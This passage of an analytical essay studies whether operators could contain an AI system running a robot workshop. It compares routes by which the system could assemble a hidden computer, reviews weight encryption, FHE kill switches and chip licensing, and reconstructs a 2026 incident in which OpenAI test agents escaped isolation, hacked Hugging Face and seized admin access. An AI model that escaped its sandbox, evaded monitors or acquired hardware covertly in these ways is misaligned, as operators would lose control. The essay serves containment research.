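A chip factory typically takes 38 months to build in the United States but 19 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to American crews not working around the clock. Robots could work day and night, so the Taiwanese figure is a better guide to how quickly an automated builder might finish.

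Costs are also rising. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, estimates that a new factory for the most advanced chips costs $55 billion or more, not the commonly quoted $20 billion. TSMC's next such factory in Taiwan will cost $48.5 billion, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. Large chip factories draw power on the order of 100 megawatts, about 8,000 times as much as the computer the system would build.

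The hardest machines to get use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Around 2021, The Brew reported that each had more than 100,000 parts, cost over $150 million and took about two years to arrive. After the factory opens, a wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) typically spends around three months in production.

The workshop needs only thirteen chips, and a single wafer has room for about 60 the size of an H100. But making one wafer takes nearly the same range of machines as making thousands, so the system can't save much by building a small factory, and a large one is impossible to hide. Each section of one TSMC site in Taiwan has 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, about eight football pitches. Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan in Texas, is meant to be the largest building in the world,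 according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026).

### Closure

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a machine system can make. In a simple test by Freitas and Zachary (1981), one imagines taking a factory apart completely. The factory is fully self-replicating only if it can make enough of every piece, fast enough.

Adding machines to fill the gaps can create new gaps, because those machines have parts too. Suppose a factory starts with $N$ kinds of part, and each kind requires on average $r$ further kinds to make it. The total is then

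$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

if $r$ is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds of part at the start, the total is 2,000 if $r$ is 0.5 and 100,000 if $r$ is 0.99. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary note that industry as a whole has already passed this test, since the world's machines do make all the world's machines. Nobody knows how small such a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

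NASA's 1980 study applied these ideas to a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, spend a year setting itself up and then produce its own weight in machinery every year, using about 1.7 megawatts. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract the elements it needed, turn them into parts and assemble them. Freitas and Zachary describe the numbers as crude estimates, meant to prove the principle.

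The study found that the last few per cent of closure require by far the most processing. A factory designed to use 18 chemical elements could obtain over 90 per cent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, but full closure took 45 kilograms. For the 84 elements that US industry used, full closure took 2,984 kilograms. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics among the likely imports.

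Current research has much the same gap. The engineer Alex Ellery is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon, but their electronic circuits, motors and sensors may at first have to come from Earth, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*.

Measuring closure by weight can make a system look more independent than it is. If the workshop's machines weighed 50 tonnes and their chips 20 kilograms, the workshop could make 99.96 per cent of its own equipment by weight and still be unable to build a computer. Chips are therefore a natural "vitamin", a part the system must get from outside, for the operators to control. The workshop also buys its electricity, so the operators could cut the power to a computer hidden on the premises.

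### What would weaken the bottleneck?

Older chips are easier to make. A Pentium III processor from late 1999 has about 28 million transistors and needs no extreme ultraviolet light. Matching the transistors in thirteen H100s would take about

$$\frac{13 \times 80 \times 10^9}{28 \times 10^6} \approx 37{,}000$$

of these processors. At around 20 watts each, they would draw about 740 kilowatts and still run more slowly, and they would need a great deal of memory as well. So old technology makes the factory simpler but the finished computer much easier to notice. Buying cheap modern devices is more practical. The nearly 600 television boxes that could hold the workshop's full weights, for example, would cost only about $32,000.

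A smaller model is easier for a hidden builder to copy and run because it needs fewer chips, less electricity and less transfer time. This makes it much easier to scavenge enough hardware from ordinary machines. Manufacturing chips in the workshop would still be impractical, since making even one modern accelerator requires nearly a whole chip factory.

A large automated industry could remove the bottleneck if robots eventually built and ran the chip factories. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate how fast such an industry could grow. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months.

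The estimate assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no new technology. It also describes an economy that is already automated, and getting there would be slower. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, although robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

NASA's proposed lunar factory would grow at a similar rate. If each seed copied itself once a year after the first year, there would be 512 after ten years, producing about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary calculate that if all the machines worked together on each new copy, output could reach about a million tons a year in the same time.

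Some estimates are much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources impose. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, then to use self-replicating machines and eventually to build things with atomic precision. In its work on intelligence explosions, Forethought expects chip production to be automated later than AI software or chip design, and to have the longest delays because expanding it means building new factories.

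Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises a common argument that growth could be very fast because fruit fly populations can double in days. The fruit fly example proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast factories can. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose a particular technology, state what the AI can do and estimate how long the engineering would take. It cites an analysis by Binder as a rare example of this approach. In that analysis, a minimal solar power system built by abundant robot labour doubles in weeks.

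Another objection, which the blog Cold Takes accepts, is that automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a good answer for an economy that works openly, but it doesn't help a system building in secret, because every task that still needs a person gives someone a chance to notice.

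General-purpose robots are also not the fastest way to produce things in bulk. *Toward deep automation* explains that a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each make one movement can match 1,000 general-purpose robots working in parallel. The workshop's arms are well suited to building one computer, but to start an industry they would first have to build many specialised machines, which would be hard to conceal.

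The more realistic danger is that other companies automate their factories and deliveries for ordinary commercial reasons. Thirteen accelerators could then get from a factory to a hidden computer without anyone handling them.

### What would the operators see?

The table compares the signs for a computer large enough to run the workshop's full weights. The times cover only the hardware.

| Route | Time | Purchases and deliveries | Electricity and heat | Missing materials |
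|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling finished chips | About a week after the parts arrive | Thirteen accelerators, about $325,000 | About 12 kilowatts once it runs | Some metal, or chips from machines under repair |
| Using unwitting suppliers | Two to four months | Payments for a harmless-looking product, perhaps delivered elsewhere | About 12 kilowatts, perhaps elsewhere | Probably none |
| Manufacturing the chips | At least a year and a half, and probably far longer | Tens of billions of dollars of equipment from very few suppliers | On the order of 100 megawatts | Far more than a workshop could ever use |

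Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Fans would need to move about a cubic metre of air every second to carry away 12 kilowatts, if the air warms by 10 degrees Celsius. In a busy workshop that draws 100 kilowatts, the extra electricity might look like normal variation, but it would be obvious on a holiday when the other machines were idle. A small successor running on one accelerator would be much harder to spot, since it gives off less heat than an ordinary electric heater.

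Electricity use and heat reveal a new computer only once it is on, when the copy may already be running. Purchases, deliveries and missing parts show up earlier. Weighing the scrap would reveal the theft of a steel beam but probably not of a chip. The operators should therefore keep a list of every processor and memory chip on the site, including those inside machines under repair, and have a person check it.

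The quickest way for the system to build a computer in the workshop is to assemble it from finished chips, especially if they are already in the building. Manufacturing the chips would be by far the slowest and most visible route. Using unwitting suppliers would take longer than direct assembly but may be the hardest route to detect, because the only trace at the workshop might be an order that looks like all the others. Unless the chips can't run without the operators' permission, the operators' best protection is to control what the system can order and which parts its arms can reach.

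## Can copies be made unable to run without the operators' permission?

Controls on purchases and network traffic help only if the operators catch a copy before it runs. Operators could instead make every copy depend on something that only they supply, such as a key that unlocks the weights or a licence for the chips. If a copy can't start without it, copying time is in effect infinite, and the operators are safe even if they respond slowly. This only works if the system can't make, find or steal what the copy needs.

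### Weights that only certain chips can read

The operators could encrypt the weights so that only the thirteen accelerators in the workshop's cabinet can decrypt them. If a drive containing the encrypted terabyte left the workshop, the weights on it would be unusable without the key. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so the system could not feasibly guess it and would have to steal it.

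The key has to reach the accelerators without passing through any computer that the system controls. Cloud companies already solve a similar problem for customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. For the workshop, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The manufacturer gives each accelerator a private key that never leaves the chip. The operators record the matching public keys of their thirteen chips.
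2. When an accelerator starts, it produces a report of its identity and the firmware it is running, and signs the report with its private key. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The operators' key server checks the signature and compares the report with its list of approved chips and firmware.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key for the weights so that only that accelerator can read it, and sends it.
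5. The accelerator stores the key in memory that goes blank when the power fails, and decrypts the weights as they load from the disk.

A chip outside the cabinet isn't on the list, so the server doesn't send it the key. If someone unplugs a chip and takes it away, the chip loses the key and has to request it again. Much of the technology exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its datacentres.

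The weak point is that ordinary chips can only calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere. An H100 keeps them unencrypted in the memory next to its processor, even in confidential-computing mode. To read them there, an intruder would have to open the chip's package, which the secure enclosure should detect. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) warns that today's protected areas inside chips are not secure against physical attack, and that their users have to trust the manufacturer. A manufacturer that kept a record of the private keys could impersonate any of the thirteen accelerators.

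Extracting the weights through software is easier than drilling into the hardware. If the AI system can run its own code on the accelerators, that code can copy the decrypted weights into an ordinary output file. The accelerators should therefore run only programs that the operators have signed, none of which can export weights. Banks protect their cryptographic keys similarly, with devices that use a key on request but have no command for revealing it. This restriction would prevent the workshop's system from retraining itself or writing faster low-level code for its own chips, though the operators may not want it to do either.

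Unencrypted weights also exist before the model reaches the cabinet. The company that trained it had them on thousands of accelerators and probably has backups and test copies. Encrypting the workshop's copy doesn't protect those copies, so the protection is only as good as the developer's security.

Encryption doesn't stop a successor that runs on a public model either, but it rules out the most capable kind of copy. It is well worth doing because it slows the system only slightly, and the operators can do it without new laws or the help of other chip owners.

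### Computing without decrypting

One way to remove the weak point inside the chip would be never to decrypt the weights at all. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and obtain the encrypted answer. If $E$ is encryption and $D$ is decryption, then

$$D\big(E(a) \oplus E(b)\big) = a + b \qquad D\big(E(a) \otimes E(b)\big) = a \times b$$

where $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ are operations that anyone can carry out without the key. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the rest, so in principle a whole model can run this way.

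A forum post, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, proposes training and running an AI system entirely under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). The operators would split the key into $n$ shares and give them to different custodians. Any $m$ shares would be enough to encrypt the system's inputs and decrypt its outputs. The shares would combine only inside a program scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, so that nobody could read the key from it. The custodians would monitor the decrypted inputs and outputs, and if the system behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable.

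Permanently shutting down the system requires destroying $n - m + 1$ shares, where $n$ is the number of shares and $m$ is the threshold for releasing the system. With nine custodians holding one share each and a threshold of five, any five can either shut the system down permanently or release it. If the threshold rises to seven, a thief needs seven shares to release the system and a permanent shutdown needs only three, but accidentally losing three shares would also shut it down permanently.

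The scheme is attractive because destroying the key affects every copy, including any that nobody has found. The copies could keep computing, but neither they nor anyone else could make sense of their output.

By the post's own account, the proposal would require an extremely large amount of computation. In *THOR*, Moon and colleagues (2024) ran BERT-base, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, which took about 10 minutes on one GPU. The same calculation normally takes a few milliseconds, so encryption made it roughly 100,000 times slower. They encrypted only the input. Running the model with its weights encrypted too, as the proposal requires, would take even longer.

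Much of the extra computation is needed to control noise. Each encrypted number contains a small random error that hides its value, and the error grows with every multiplication. The computer has to run a lengthy procedure to shrink the error before it makes the answer unrecoverable.

At a slowdown of 100,000 to one, a second of the workshop system's computation would take about 28 hours. To keep its normal speed, the system would need the equivalent of 1.3 million accelerators, drawing over 900 megawatts, even if the work divided perfectly between them. Specialised chips may reduce the slowdown a great deal, but even with a thousandfold improvement, each second of computation would take nearly two minutes, which is too slow to steer a robot arm. Obfuscation is even further from practical use.

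Commenters on the post objected that somebody has to read the decrypted output, and that fooling this person may be easier than breaking the encryption. Faster chips wouldn't solve that problem. One commenter added that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. The proposal's author replied that the switch does nothing about stolen weights, whereas stolen FHE weights are useless without the key. The reply is fair, but weights bound to particular chips have the same advantage and run at close to full speed. FHE would be the better choice only if the operators expected someone to get inside the chips undetected.

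### A licence for every capable chip

Under universal licensing, no capable chip anywhere could run for long without a current licence. Encrypting a model's weights restricts only that model, but licensing would in principle also stop a successor built on a public model, because the successor would need chips too.

CNAS published the most influential early plan in January 2024. Under this plan, every high-performance datacentre AI chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. If a flaw were found in the firmware, owners would have to install the corrected version to keep using their chips.

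CNAS argued that this was a smaller step than it sounds. iPhones already use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, many online games use a security chip to catch cheats, and some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. Protection against a determined attacker with physical access was still missing. CNAS distinguished three settings, in which the chip's owner makes little effort to get around the controls, cheats in secret, or attacks them openly. It proposed starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident for places that inspectors can visit, and finally making them tamper-proof.

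CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security, a range Ansari also cites. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay, cites four to eight years from the same CNAS report for fully tamper-proof chips. The two ranges probably describe different levels of protection, and a system with machine tools and a strong motive to tamper requires the higher level. The essay also reports that work on flexHEGs, the most complete enclosure design, seems to have stalled for lack of funding and commercial demand.

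CNAS designed the scheme for export controls, so it leaves a gap when used to contain an AI system. A licence lets a chip run but doesn't determine which program it runs. If a copy of the workshop's system rented thirteen accelerators from a cloud company, the company would already have valid licences for them, and the copy would run without anyone having approved it.

Closing the gap would require licences that name the permitted software, with a check inside the chip. This would be far more intrusive because the licensing authority would have to approve the programs of every company that uses AI chips. A milder version would let companies choose their own software. Once a copy was found, the authority would refuse to renew the licences of the chips running it, and the copy would stop within one licence period. This would be a big improvement, since at present nobody can shut off a copy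 on a stranger's computer without the stranger's help. Unlike the stricter version, though, it would require someone to notice the copy and locate it.

In either version, some company or government, rather than the workshop's operators, would control the switch for most of the world's chips, which raises other objections.

### The chips that already exist

Licences built into new chips do nothing about old ones. The fast growth of the industry helps here. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow by a constant factor $g$ each year and have done so for a long time, the total stock grows by the same factor:

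$$\int_{-\infty}^{t} s_0\, g^{u}\, du = \frac{s_0}{\ln g}\, g^{t}$$

Here $s_0$ is the rate of sales at time zero. Suppose that every new chip needs a licence from some date, and no old chip wears out. The unlicensed share of the world's AI computing power $t$ years after that date is $2.5^{-t}$. The same formula implies that the last two years of sales make up 84 per cent of the stock, which is consistent with the "large majority" that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives for the same period.

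The table starts from the stock of AI chips in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100).

| Years after licensing begins | Total stock | Unlicensed stock | Unlicensed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 15 million | 100% |
| 1 | 37.5 million | 15 million | 40% |
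| 2 | 94 million | 15 million | 16% |
| 3 | 234 million | 15 million | 6.4% |

The falling share of unlicensed chips helps a government that wants to prevent secret projects from training the largest models, because that training takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. It helps much less with containing a copy, because the number of unlicensed chips doesn't shrink. The workshop's system needs to find only thirteen H100-equivalents to run a copy, and the unlicensed stock of 15 million is enough for over a million copies.

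If a fifth of the old chips went out of service each year, 7.7 million H100-equivalents would still be in use after three years, enough to run almost 600,000 copies. Chips that leave a datacentre often go to second-hand dealers, who may be less careful about who buys them.

Delay makes the problem much worse, because unlicensed chips keep accumulating while engineers develop licensed ones. Assuming sales keep growing at the same rate, the unlicensed stock will be about 59 million H100-equivalents if licensing begins 18 months after January 2026 (the short end of the CNAS range), and 586 million if it begins after four years. Simple licences introduced early might therefore do more good than excellent ones introduced late, at least against copies that lack the tools to attack a chip.

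Incomplete coverage has a similar effect. CNAS pointed out that only a few allied countries would need to agree, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. But one of the five large chip designers that Epoch AI tracks is Huawei, in China. If a tenth of new computing power stayed outside the scheme, the unlicensed stock in the table would grow from 15 million to 37 million in three years, and would never fall below 10 per cent of the total.

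*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists several ways to deal with old chips. A firmware update is the fastest, but owners can avoid it by keeping their chips offline, and firmware is easier to defeat than hardware. Companies could fit protective hardware to existing servers, or replace the chips in major datacentres, which would take perhaps three to five years. Scrapping every old chip would be the most thorough option and by far the most expensive. The essay estimates that tamper-proof licensed chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037, and retrofitted tamper-evident ones between 2029 and 2033. These dates assume generous funding and willing chipmakers, so they are closer to a best case than a forecast.

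All of this concerns datacentre chips. CNAS understandably wanted to leave most consumer hardware alone, but an 8-billion-parameter successor can run on a gaming computer, and Zhou and Freeman's tests used television boxes. Universal licensing could plausibly make it hard to run a large model without permission, but covering every device that could run a small one would mean licensing most of the world's electronics.

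### What US law would require

The chip-security bill closest to passing in the United States concerns the location of chips and would not require permission to run them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it is one of three export-control measures in the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. A day later, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

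In June, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed a measure that falls far short of a licence, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Inspections, statements from a trusted company or location checks would all count. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. The amendment explicitly does not direct the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

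*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the 2025 bill by the Center for AI Safety, calls this an explicit ban on kill switches. The wording in Huizenga's text is weaker. Under it, the law doesn't order the department to require a kill switch, but chipmakers are still free to build one. An earlier version would have had the department assess whether chips needed extra mechanisms to check their workloads, slow the chips down or switch them off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

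To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and measures how long the chip's signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within about half a millisecond proves that the chip is less than 50 miles away. The Center for AI Safety gives roughly that distance as the method's accuracy, and stresses that a chip that fails the check keeps working normally. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

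A copy of the workshop's system could therefore run on a chip that complied fully with the law. The law's most useful provision for containment may be the one that lets the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported AI chip. CNAS considered ownership tracking essential to any licensing scheme. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the record is optional. Rehman also calculates from the March version that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes. At the present rate of growth, the world's AI computing power would be 39 times as large by then.

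The smuggling that prompted the bill also suggests how easily people might evade a licensing scheme. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, despite export controls. That is enough hardware to run more than 10,000 copies of the workshop's system.

### Machines and microbes that depend on a supply

Ralph Merkle, who helped to invent public-key cryptography, proposed a "broadcast architecture" for self-replicating machines in the 1990s. As Freitas and Merkle describe it in their 2004 book, the machines store no plans of their own, and a central computer broadcasts each instruction they carry out. The machines stop if the broadcast stops, and a machine that is out of range can't reproduce.

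The workshop's arms already work much like this, since they follow commands from the cabinet and do little without them. But those commands come from the AI system that the operators want to contain. Merkle's design prevents machines from multiplying by accident or after they get lost. It offers no protection if the AI system deliberately puts a full set of plans into a machine. Encrypted weights are the closest equivalent that would still work, because they keep the plans unreadable wherever they are copied.

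Biologists have built the same dependence into living cells and measured how often it fails. The US National Institutes of Health recommends that fewer than one engineered microbe in 100 million should be able to escape its containment. Three experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* show what is possible:

- Mandell and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential proteins so that they worked only with an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. In their best strains, they found no escapees among about a trillion cells, which puts the escape rate below roughly $2 \times 10^{-12}$.
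- Rovner and colleagues (2015), in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, made three essential genes depend on a synthetic amino acid. They found no escapees among about 100 billion cells, in tests that lasted up to 20 days.
- Chan and colleagues (2016), in *"Deadman" and "Passcode" microbial kill switches*, built genetic circuits that kill the cell unless particular chemicals are present. The best version of the "Deadman" switch left fewer than one cell in a million alive within hours.

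The "Deadman" circuit is a genetic version of an expiring permission. It performed much worse than dependence on a nutrient, partly because a single mutation can disable a poison, while a cell that lacks a working protein must evolve a new way to build it. The same reasoning favours Petrie's security blocks, which sit in the chip's essential logic, over a separate circuit that only switches the chip off.

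Even these rates don't guarantee containment at industrial scale. A 10,000-litre tank can hold around $10^{16}$ bacteria. At the upper limit from Mandell and colleagues' test, about 22,000 of them could escape, though the true number may well be zero.

The comparison fails in a more basic way, because microbes do not plan. Their mutations occur regardless of what would help the cell, so researchers can count the failures among a trillion cells and expect a similar rate next time. An AI system could look for a weakness that all its safeguards share, such as the server that holds the keys, and behave well in every test until it expected to exploit that weakness successfully.

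The synthetic amino acids also work because the bacteria can't find them outside the laboratory. But chips that run without a licence are already in datacentres, offices and warehouses all over the world, and the workshop's system could order them under a false name.

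## Would the operators notice in time?

Chips that run without a licence are easy to find, so the operators can't assume that an escaped copy will fail to start. They have to stop the system before a copy gets out, and how long that takes depends at least as much on people as on equipment. The best evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents spent days on systems they weren't supposed to reach, even though several alarms had gone off beforehand.

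### Four delays

The earlier formula for response time put everything between the alarm and the shutoff under deciding. In practice people first have to work out what the alarm means, which can take much longer than choosing what to do about it. Response time therefore has four parts:

$$T_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

How soon the operators notice depends on how often someone or something checks, and how likely each check is to catch the problem. Daily inspections of the workshop's seals can reveal tampering within hours. A sensor that reports every minute can reveal it within minutes, but only if it can detect that kind of interference.

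How long operators take to understand an alarm depends on how much evidence there is and who has it. A hole in the cabinet is easier to interpret than thousands of log entries split among three teams, especially if the system's normal work looks much like an attack.

Operators take longer to decide if few people have the authority to stop the system, or if a mistaken stop would be expensive. If the system keeps running by default until someone is sure that it is dangerous, every doubt adds to the delay. Pausing it until someone is sure that it is safe avoids this problem, though operators then lose working time whenever they have doubts.

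The last part, shutting off, depends on the length of the licence and the number of machines running the system. The workshop has one cabinet, while a large AI company may have to find and stop the same model in hundreds of places.

### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and the times are in UTC.

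| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet without permission for the first time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; responders trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
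| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines; at 16:07 they run their first command on one |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm about activity on its own network |
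| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version it has found of the main model involved |

OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after they first reached it in May. Hugging Face was faster, cutting off the intruders about 58 hours after they first obtained secrets from its machines.

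Even 58 hours was a long time given how fast the agents worked. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of these on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. According to OpenAI's report, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a single machine to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. On average, the workshop's daily inspection would take longer than that just to find a broken seal.

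The technical report mentions no copying of model weights. The agents took passwords and access keys, private source code and test datasets. The largest file for which the report gives a size was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the workshop's terabyte. Weights could have been copied without the report mentioning it, but the agents were looking for test answers, and nothing in either company's account suggests that they tried to copy themselves. The incident is therefore evidence of how slowly people respond, but it provides little evidence of how fast a system would copy itself if it tried. At the 54 minutes per copy that Palisade measured, a system could have made more than 60 copies in a row in 58 hours.

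Most of the times on OpenAI's side come only from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a six-day study of the agents, conducted inside OpenAI's offices, but covers events only up to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set those limits. Nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of what its staff did on 19 and 20 July.

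### Alarms without understanding

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before 19 July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the internal server, and others using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alarm to the hacking test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. After the outage on 4 July, the security team fixed the flaw it had found, cleared the server and allowed testing to resume. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

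Counting from the alarm on 27 June, the operators noticed a problem almost immediately but took three weeks to understand it. The knowledge existed, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. They treated the event as a compromised server, which it was, and repaired the server. OpenAI also concedes that misbehaving agents don't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so no single team was clearly responsible for the problem.

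The test itself probably made this worse. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop them, so staff expected to see signs of hacking. The workshop's operators would have a similar difficulty, since a robot arm that handles circuit boards all day looks much the same when it is building a computer for itself.

Hugging Face also had trouble understanding what was happening. According to noze, several layers of its security system produced warnings, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. In a passage that skybrian reposts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the agents' many failed actions hid the few that worked. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that serious warnings would in future page a responder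 within minutes on any day.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused much of the work because it contained real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The workshop's operators would also need to have a tool for reading the logs ready beforehand, and it can't be the system they are investigating.

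Neither company could identify the source on its own. Hugging Face knew that an AI was attacking it but not whose. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about some stolen Hugging Face passwords it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the attacker had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that the attacker was its own system.

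A victim can block an attack but can't switch off the AI behind it. After Hugging Face cut the connection on 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and kept working for another six days. Operators can shorten this part of the delay by publishing contact details for someone who answers at any hour.

### From the alarm to the shutoff

The most serious damage to OpenAI's own network came after the monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July. The first attempt to stop the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm, and the agents kept working in the meantime. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which gave access to the monitoring tool's sensors. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

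Shutting everything off took longer still. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of models that included the model mainly responsible, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access.

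OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour. Before the break-in, OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitoring is now compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

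Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the people on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. If the procedure had covered the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, and both steps had taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets.

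The rule still depends on people answering their pagers. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and aims to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". That would have been much earlier than the actual alarm, which came eight days after the breach. But the agents had been on the internet for more than three days when they got into Hugging Face, so an alarm one day before the breach could still have come two days after they got out. Two days would probably be enough for a system to send its weights elsewhere.

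The claim is also easier to meet in hindsight, because OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve the monitors for its review. These agents wrote down quite openly what they were doing, and an AI system that avoided writing down its plans would be harder to catch this way.

### Is eleven days unusual?

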